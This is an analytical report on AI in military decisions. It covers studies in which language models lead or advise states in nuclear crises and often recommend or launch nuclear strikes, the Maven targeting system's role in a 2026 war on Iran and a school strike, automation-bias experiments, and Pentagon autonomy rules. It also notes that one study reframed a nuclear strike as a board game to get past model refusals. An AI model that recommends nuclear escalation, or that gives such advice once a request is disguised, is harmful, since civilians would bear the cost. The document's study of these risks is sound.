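The scoring in Payne's game directly rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and the larger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. Suppose one side launches a major conventional offensive, which is worth 80. If the other side responds with the same action, the gap is zero. If it proposes a ceasefire, worth minus 15, the gap is 95 and it loses territory. If it launches a limited nuclear strike, worth 450, the gap is 370 and it gains a large amount of territory.

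The models did not see these numbers, but they saw the results of earlier turns and could notice which moves worked. A lead of five points won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a leader could devastate the enemy's cities and be declared the winner. Under these rules, the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it first appears. In a real crisis a government might make a concession in return for something, but Payne's game gave players no way to exchange binding concessions.

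Deadlines had a similar effect, since they turned a slow loss into a final one. But Payne used different stories for the games with and without deadlines, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and rising powers. In one of the games with a deadline, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that took such action was partly following instructions. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline mattered.

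Payne also added accidents, which gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, never milder. If each side makes ten such moves at the lowest risk, the chance of at least one accident is about 64 percent. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. A critic on the forum LessWrong summarized the result in a mock headline, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*. Accidents belong in a simulation of nuclear war, but Payne's settings determined how often they occurred in this one.

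League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a small challenge to his results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They let the models describe their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first gave them no goals. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

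League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves caused their results to differ from those of Payne's games. They propose running one model through one crisis a few hundred times, changing only those two features.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) made a stated goal even more prominent. Nine models advised a country whose leaders expected to win against an enemy without nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Each model faced three situations in four languages, 30 times each.

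GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already sure to win. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in French and Portuguese.

In a further test, the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. When the same English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is more concerned with victims, which is plausible but untested. For a government, the rise from 40 to 93 percent may be more worrying, because an official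 could easily add an instruction to reason in English without expecting it to affect the advice.

### Repeating the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, far more than the other studies. Half of its 151 short scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the models advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

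The share of escalation answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have produced 40 percent. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Averaged across the models, the share was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy, since the models often cited the policies of the state they were advising.

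All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, two staff officers who each ask it once will get conflicting advice about a third of the time, and neither will know unless they compare answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

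GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs:

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a long crisis | 1 of 6 times |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country that would win or lose by a set turn | 8 of 8 times |
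| Touchent | Advise leaders who expect to win and face no retaliation | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

The percentages differ so much that it is misleading to speak of a single tendency to escalate, although they are not strictly comparable because the studies measured different things. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war.

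League and Dawson's suggestion that the goals of the game matter more fits GPT-5.2's results better, because its training did not change between Payne's games. But the rules cannot explain everything either, because Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 received the same instructions in the same hopeless mismatch in Touchent's game, yet one never launched and the other almost always did.

### What the games cannot show about real states

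Panda and Reddie object to treating these games as evidence of how a nuclear war between human leaders would unfold. People in a wargame bring professional experience, habits they may not be able to explain and fear for their careers, and researchers can question them afterwards. A game between models provides evidence about the models. League and Dawson agree but think this evidence is useful, because they expect people and AI systems to make such decisions together.

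Real governments also have choices that the games left out, such as asking for more information, consulting an ally or privately making a conditional offer. Jensen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by adding "None of the above" to some questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. On arms control they chose it in 14 of 24, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. The original questions had offered only cooperation or refusal, so they made the models look less cooperative than they were.

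A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running such a game a thousand times would measure this error more precisely but would not remove it. Researchers would need an outside comparison, such as human players or a problem with a known solution. For nuclear war there is no real case to check against, and Jensen and colleagues have not yet collected experts' answers to their scenarios.

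The results also apply only to the model versions tested. By December 2026 companies had replaced even the newest of these. A military system would add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which might change the model's advice. Before relying on such a system, a government would have to test it in the complete form its staff would use, and repeat the tests after each update.

### How people respond to machine advice

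None of these experiments included a person who could reject the model's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how people respond to such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

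Automation bias did not decline steadily as people learned more about AI. Those who knew a little were prone to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it more accurately. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers more confident in a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture:

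| Response to the AI | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

These percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it in 8.3 percent of their answers and the public in 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

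Kahn and colleagues interpret the second row as people rejecting correct advice, and conclude that this was much more common than automation bias. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. If about half the rounds had correct advice, roughly nine in ten participants who received it kept their first answer, and many of them had probably been right from the start. The true rate of overruling correct advice is probably much lower than 45 percent.

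Training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the experiment cannot prove it because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were more likely to study science or engineering and had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, against 52 percent for the public. They also took part three years later than the public, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The difference in resisting wrong advice remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not adjust for the three-year gap.

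The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), and cared little whether it was a person or a machine. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of the cadets' good judgment. That would be right if the label were accurate, but in the experiment the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. Officers who trust test results depend on the tests resembling the war they fight, and Patriot's tests did not resemble the 2003 war.

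A system's good record can also make people less careful, because an officer who has seen it give 200 good recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

Distrust of automated systems can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues give Iran Air Flight 655 as an example, though they wrongly state that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian.

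In both experiments, people could usually see the right answer for themselves. A president deciding whether a limited strike would persuade an enemy to stop has no picture to check the advice against. Cadets who are good at catching a misidentified aircraft might be no better than anyone else at judging that kind of advice. Neither experiment tested experienced commanders or senior officials.

### An invented example of ranked advice

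The numbers in this example are invented. A commander has to respond to an attack across a border, and a decision-support system proposes three options. It rates each from 0 to 100 for military effect, speed and safety from escalation, and combines the ratings into a weighted total. Under the developer's weights, military effect counts for 50 percent of the total, speed for 30 percent and safety for 20 percent. A more cautious set of weights would be 30, 20 and 50 percent.

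| Option | Effect | Speed | Safety | Total, developer's weights | Total, cautious weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce and wait | 30 | 50 | 90 | 48 | 64 |
| Strike 4 airfields | 60 | 80 | 50 | 64 | 59 |
| Strike 30 targets | 90 | 70 | 10 | 68 | 46 |

The largest attack ranks first under the developer's weights and last under the cautious weights, although the facts about the options are the same. The commander sees only the ranking and a paragraph explaining each option.

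Suppose that commanders who received the three options without a ranking would wait 50 percent of the time, strike the airfields 30 percent of the time and strike all 30 targets 20 percent of the time. Suppose also that a ranking leads them to accept the top option without further thought in 40 percent of cases, and that otherwise they choose as before. The chance of the largest attack is then:

- with the developer's weights, 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52 percent
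- with the cautious weights, 0.60 × 0.20, or 12 percent

In both cases the commander approves the list of options, selects one and signs the order. The record therefore contains three human approvals, even though a setting chosen months earlier has made the largest attack more than four times as likely. This can happen without the commander being careless, since in the other 60 percent of cases the commander considers all three options and ignores the ranking.

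If the weights reflected what the commander's superiors wanted, the ranking would help the commander apply their policy faster. The superiors would have to set or approve the weights before the crisis, much as a president approves guidance for a nuclear war plan. The system could also show how the ranking changes under different weights, so the commander could see that the choice between waiting and a large attack depends on how much escalation matters. Different weights would still not help if the list omitted the best response, such as a private offer to the enemy.

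Armed forces could measure the effect of the ranking in exercises by giving half the officers the list in reverse order. If officers choose the largest attack 52 percent of the time when it comes first and 12 percent when it comes last, the ranking accounts for the difference.

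## AI in operational planning and targeting, 2024 to 2026

The US military used a language model in a war while researchers were testing such models in fictional crises. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, which finds possible targets, proposes ways to attack them and sends out the resulting orders. One strike that day hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

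The United States fought this war with conventional weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continues, including on NC3 cybersecurity. Maven can still be compared with the SIOP because it speeds up work that the planners in Omaha did, such as choosing targets and assigning weapons to them.

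### How Maven helps to make a plan

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that by 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In February 2024, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, a CENTCOM official said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of recent American strikes in Iraq and Syria. The US military had never said this publicly about particular strikes.

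The table below combines CSIS's description with those of Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven and later led the Pentagon's AI centre. Shanahan was speaking on a panel that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*.

| Step | What the software can do | What people do |
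|---|---|---|
| Merge intelligence | Show video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Interpret the picture |
| Find targets | Draw a box around a possible target and label it | Confirm or correct the label |
| Nominate targets | List targets by type and rank them by importance | Propose targets for attack |
| Match weapons | Rank aircraft and other forces by distance, fuel and time to strike | Select one |
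| Draft courses of action | Suggest directions of attack and munitions | Choose a plan |
| Approve the attack | Display the proposal | A commander, usually a three-star officer, accepts or rejects it |
| Send the order | Pass it to the unit that will carry it out | Order the strike on screen |
| Assess the result | Read damage reports and draw up a new target list | Decide whether to strike again |

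Very sensitive targets may need approval from a four-star officer, the secretary of defense or the White House. It is unclear from public descriptions whether Maven would block an order the commander had not approved, as a coded lock blocks the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

Language models let officers work with the system in ordinary English. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant about enemy forces, received several proposed courses of action and used the same screen to start carrying one out. A model can also look for patterns across thousands of detections by other programs. In March 2026 Palantir described feeding detections from another company's AI system into Maven, where an AI assistant could analyse them. It also described a similar arrangement in which the assistant used drone data to recommend next steps. If a detection program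 mistook a bus for a missile launcher, the assistant could base an otherwise sensible plan on that mistake, and an officer who read only the plan might not notice.

The time available for human review depends on the kind of target. Staff find and check "deliberate" targets in advance and keep them in a database. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that CENTCOM's intelligence staff keep thousands of these, along with lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not strike. Other staff match weapons to the targets and build a war plan, and the operations team turns it into orders that usually cover the next two days. "Dynamic" targets, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel, appear during the fighting. Shanahan said that getting from discovery of a dynamic target to a commander's decision could take less than ten minutes.

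### The war with Iran

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the fullest official account in May. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, says that Maven and a companion data platform enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He adds that CENTCOM now synchronises its targeting in hours instead of weeks. More than 50,000 people use Maven, and its display is shared by users from operators in the field to the president.

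According to the White House, the 13,000 strikes took 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The targets included more than 2,000 connected with command and control, 1,500 with air defence and 1,450 with industry. The pace was fastest at the start. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that it had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Maven's language model was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since barred from its suppliers' military products in a dispute over limits on its use. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven and Claude had "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That is fewer than the 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and many of the others may have come from lists people had drawn up before the war. Shanahan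 also thought it fair to ask how much of Maven's work was AI and how much was merging and matching data.

Maven's speed is much better documented than its accuracy. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that language models later raised the number of targets Maven could process to 5,000 a day, compared with fewer than 100 before it used AI. If so, planning no longer limited the number of strikes, since American forces never reported hitting close to 5,000 targets in a day.

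The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven had performed in Iran. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. Those figures describe earlier software working alone, so they do not measure how often analysts using the 2026 version made mistakes.

### The strike on the school in Minab

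The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking. CENTCOM officers had worked out the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Estimates of deaths range from about 150 to 175.

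The correct information was available years earlier. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The Decoder, recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database.

Officials and journalists disagree about AI's part in the school strike in Iran. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Shanahan, who said he had few facts about the case, thought the school was a deliberate target from an existing database and that commanders had probably approved it quickly for that reason. But according to Klare, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment found that the site "had been added to an AI-generated target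 list without adequate human supervision".

Later reports concern whether people or software should have caught the old data. In July three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources said these warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development software. In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. As summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the review blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. With Maven's help, staff had spent minutes on target lists that once took hours. Some expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about the site, but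 it did not.

According to CNN's sources, people ignored the software's warnings, while Bloomberg's sources said people relied on a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were about old data in general and not Minab in particular, or if the two reports concern different programs. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

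The original error therefore lay in records that people had failed to update. It remains disputed whether AI put the school on the list of targets to strike, and whether confidence in Maven led staff to skip a check. The investigators' full report might settle both points. Members of Congress said, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM had held it since then. The report was still unreleased in September.

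In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), Rebecca Crootof objects to treating software as the main culprit. She compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan on a hospital in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on a misidentified group in 2021, which killed ten civilians. Staffing decisions before Minab support her argument. The Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for civilian harm reviewed the site. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. At Minab, this check would have helped only if the second source was newer than the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry, which people had produced.

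### How much time reviewers had

On 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled targeting, because the software leaves less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, where "authenticate" means to confirm that the software has identified a target correctly. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, apparently the same hearing, covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

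One of the commission's witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, had earlier estimated that 1,000 strikes in a day left about 70 seconds for each decision. The correct figure is 86 seconds, since a day has 86,400. The same division for the other reported rates gives:

| Reported rate | Targets per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 38 days | about 340 | about 4 minutes |
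| After three weeks | 300 to 500 | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Maven's reported capacity | 5,000 | 17 seconds |

These are average intervals between targets. They would equal the time spent reviewing each target only if one person checked every target, day and night, and nobody had checked any of them before. A team with 20 people always on duty could spend almost 29 minutes of working time on each of 1,000 targets in a day. Staff might also have studied many of the first day's targets for weeks before the war.

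According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that one person had prepared 1,000 targets in two weeks, a job that took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target took about ten minutes. The 2003 analysts would have spent between 52 and 104 hours on each if they worked 40-hour weeks. But Sankar was promoting his company's product, and preparing a target is a different job from approving it. Stanley's "seconds" are also imprecise, since he does not say whether they include human review.

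A reliable figure would require records of when each target was nominated, who examined it and for how long. The Pentagon may not have kept them. Tech Policy Press reports that the Pentagon, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

An officer with an hour to study the old database entry might still have approved the strike on the school, but the 2018 satellite image might have stopped it even if the officer had only a minute to decide. Feldstein similarly asked whether reviewers had the time or inclination to check how old their information was. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces should test the whole process under realistic pressure, including the data, displays, operators and chain of command, because a model that does well alone may do badly when people have seconds to judge thousands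 of its outputs. Such a test could include outdated database entries as well as false targets.

### The comparison with the SIOP

Supporters of these systems can cite almost every complaint about SIOP-62 as an argument for them. Planners could not rework that plan quickly and needed months to write new options. Conventional air planning is faster but still follows a 72-hour cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software could make that cycle shorter and more flexible while keeping human judgment. It considers the software easier to obtain than the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

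A commander might reject a plan to strike 200 targets and ask for one that hits only air-defence radars more than two kilometres from any town. A staff working by hand might need a day to sort the list, reassign the aircraft and check their fuel. Software could do most of this in minutes, so the commander could ask for more versions. Faster planning would then give the commander more options and make it easier to change a plan after the war has begun. General Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can search data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports an attack from AI that controls it.

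Critics reply that although the commander still makes the final decision, software now largely determines what the commander sees, including whether a restrained option appears. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, told a newspaper that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as these tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration to gain speed.

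The effect of AI on targeting depends heavily on how commanders use the time it saves. Shanahan said he had once hoped AI would give analysts more time to review their work, but he was no longer sure because the pressure to do more had become so intense. In his experience, about two weeks into every American war, commanders start asking for more targets. In Iran, much of the time saved seems to have gone into carrying out more strikes, since CSIS describes the first day's 1,000 strikes as ten times what was possible before Maven. Shanahan questioned the value of such numbers and suggested that ten well-chosen targets might sometimes be enough. The civilian review of 1989 had found a similar habit in Omaha, where planners started with the weapons they had and looked for targets to match.

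Striking more targets can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a command strikes 100 targets a day and one in 100 is a mistake. If new software halves the error rate but the command now strikes 1,000 targets a day, the number of mistaken strikes rises from one a day to five.

The comparison is weaker for stopping an attack once it has begun. A president who ordered SIOP-62 would have released the whole attack with one decision. In Iran, commanders approved targets throughout a campaign of more than five weeks, so they could have paused it, corrected the database or removed a whole class of targets after the first day. Those steps could not have undone the strike on the school, but some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, early enough to recheck other old entries. A large nuclear attack would leave no time to learn from mistakes and correct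 later strikes.

Drafting a new attack plan is only one of the delays in a nuclear crisis, so faster planning would also help less there. It would not help at all if a president had two minutes to respond to a warning.

Speed makes it harder for civilians to inspect both conventional and nuclear plans. McNamara could at least ask for tables of SIOP-63's weapons and casualties, but a plan that changes every few hours has no settled version. Civilians could instead set the rules that produce each version, such as how old a target's data may be, how much weight the ranking gives to civilian deaths and which targets always need a second reviewer. They would have to set these rules before a war, then check samples of the approved targets to see whether staff had followed them once the pace increased.

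## Pentagon rules on autonomy and human judgment, 2012 to 2026

Since November 2012 the Pentagon has had written rules, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that can choose their own targets. The directive requires testing, a legal review and, for some weapons, the approval of senior officials, but it bans no class of weapon. It covers only weapon systems, so a planning program such as Maven may fall outside it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed on 3 September, and in early December there was no public sign of a new version.

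### What the directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can select targets itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and steer itself towards one, but it is meant to hit only what an operator has selected, which can be a single target or a "specific target group". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of the directive, gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group and excludes types of target, such as one model of tank. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used the term without defining it.

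These are the main differences between the two versions:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | A discrete group, not a type of target |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
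| Systems that are not weapons | Not mentioned, apart from unarmed vehicles | Expressly excluded |
| Emergency waiver of the review rules | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception |

A weapon's category depends partly on how the military plans to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. An armed force could remove that step by changing its procedures, and the drone would look the same. Under the 2023 directive, American commanders would need specific approval before using a weapon this way.

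The directive applies less clearly to software that only proposes a plan. If a launcher's own computer ranks possible targets for its operator, the ranking software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon has to test it under the directive. If a separate planning program sends the same ranking to the same operator, the program is probably not a weapon system and the directive would not apply to it, even though it might rank targets for hundreds of launchers.

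CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security also asks the Pentagon to clarify how it would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. The law of war still applies to the strikes that planning software suggests, and the Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for testing of the department's AI in general. But no rule in the directive would require senior officials to approve a program like Maven.

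### Limits on an engagement

Both versions require designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Neither defines an appropriate level, but both contain more specific requirements about when an attack has to end.

A 2012 Pentagon directive required a weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. The 2023 version also required it to stay within the area they intended and meet other conditions. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits has to end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon could comply whether its commander allowed a ten-minute search of a valley or a two-day search along an entire front.

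Operators also need clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. If the weapon is operator-supervised, they must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. One of the AI principles incorporated in the 2023 version calls for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive does not require a working link to every weapon throughout an attack. A weapon that has lost contact can stop only if its own software detects a reason to. It may not detect one if it has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher inside the permitted area.

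The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing targets that no operator had selected if its communications link broke. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The practical change is probably small, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction about one of the most likely failures in a war with heavy jamming.

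### Testing and senior review

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

At the first stage, reviewers check the design, including whether it allows for human judgment, stays within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they check whether realistic tests have confirmed this, whether operators have adequate training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings requires a new review.

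The directive requires tests against an enemy that adapts, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. In 2012 the stated purpose was to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, which the 2023 version changed to providing "sufficient confidence" that they would. The directive sets no general pass mark, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum reliability standards.

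If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it will make mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of attacks. At just under that rate, 1,000 attacks would still produce nearly ten mistakes on average. The estimate holds only if the trials resemble wartime conditions, and Patriot's trials did not resemble those it met in 2003. The 2023 directive addresses this problem by requiring the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for further tests.

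Patriot would probably not need senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some that apply non-lethal force, such as jamming. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments on automation bias, headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that defensive weapons have existed for decades and that the Pentagon's ordinary reviews are enough for them. Patriot's record in 2003 gives reason to doubt that long service is enough evidence of safety, though a review by three senior officials might have missed the same faults.

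The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict these reviews are. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons that year. Secrecy about a weapon's abilities may be justified, but without a count of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot judge whether the review changes anything.

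### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. The drones arrive 20 minutes later, after the tanks have separated to take cover. The definitions do not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

Suppose the formation has 12 tanks, each able to drive at 30 kilometres an hour in any direction. After five minutes, a tank could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, it could be up to 10 kilometres away, anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Making the delay four times as long therefore makes the area 16 times as large, and much more likely to contain something the commander has never seen.

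Suppose the approved area contains four more tanks of the same model, whose crews are surrendering. If the drones recognise only the model and choose at random among all 16 tanks, a quarter of their attacks will be on surrendering crews. Twelve drones would make an average of three such attacks, even though every drone hit a tank of the approved type inside the approved area.

How the directive would classify the swarm depends on what the drones do when the formation breaks up:

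| What the drones do | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Keep the 12 tanks in view and follow each one | Semi-autonomous, because the operator selected those tanks |
| Send back new pictures and wait for an operator to choose | Semi-autonomous |
| Search the area for any tank of that model | Autonomous, because the drones are choosing from a type |

The 20-minute gap rules out the first option unless another aircraft has watched the tanks throughout, and jamming may rule out the second. If both are ruled out, the commander is left with a swarm that must either search by itself or abandon the attack. Limiting the search area would reduce the danger, but "any tank of this model" would still not be a specific target group.

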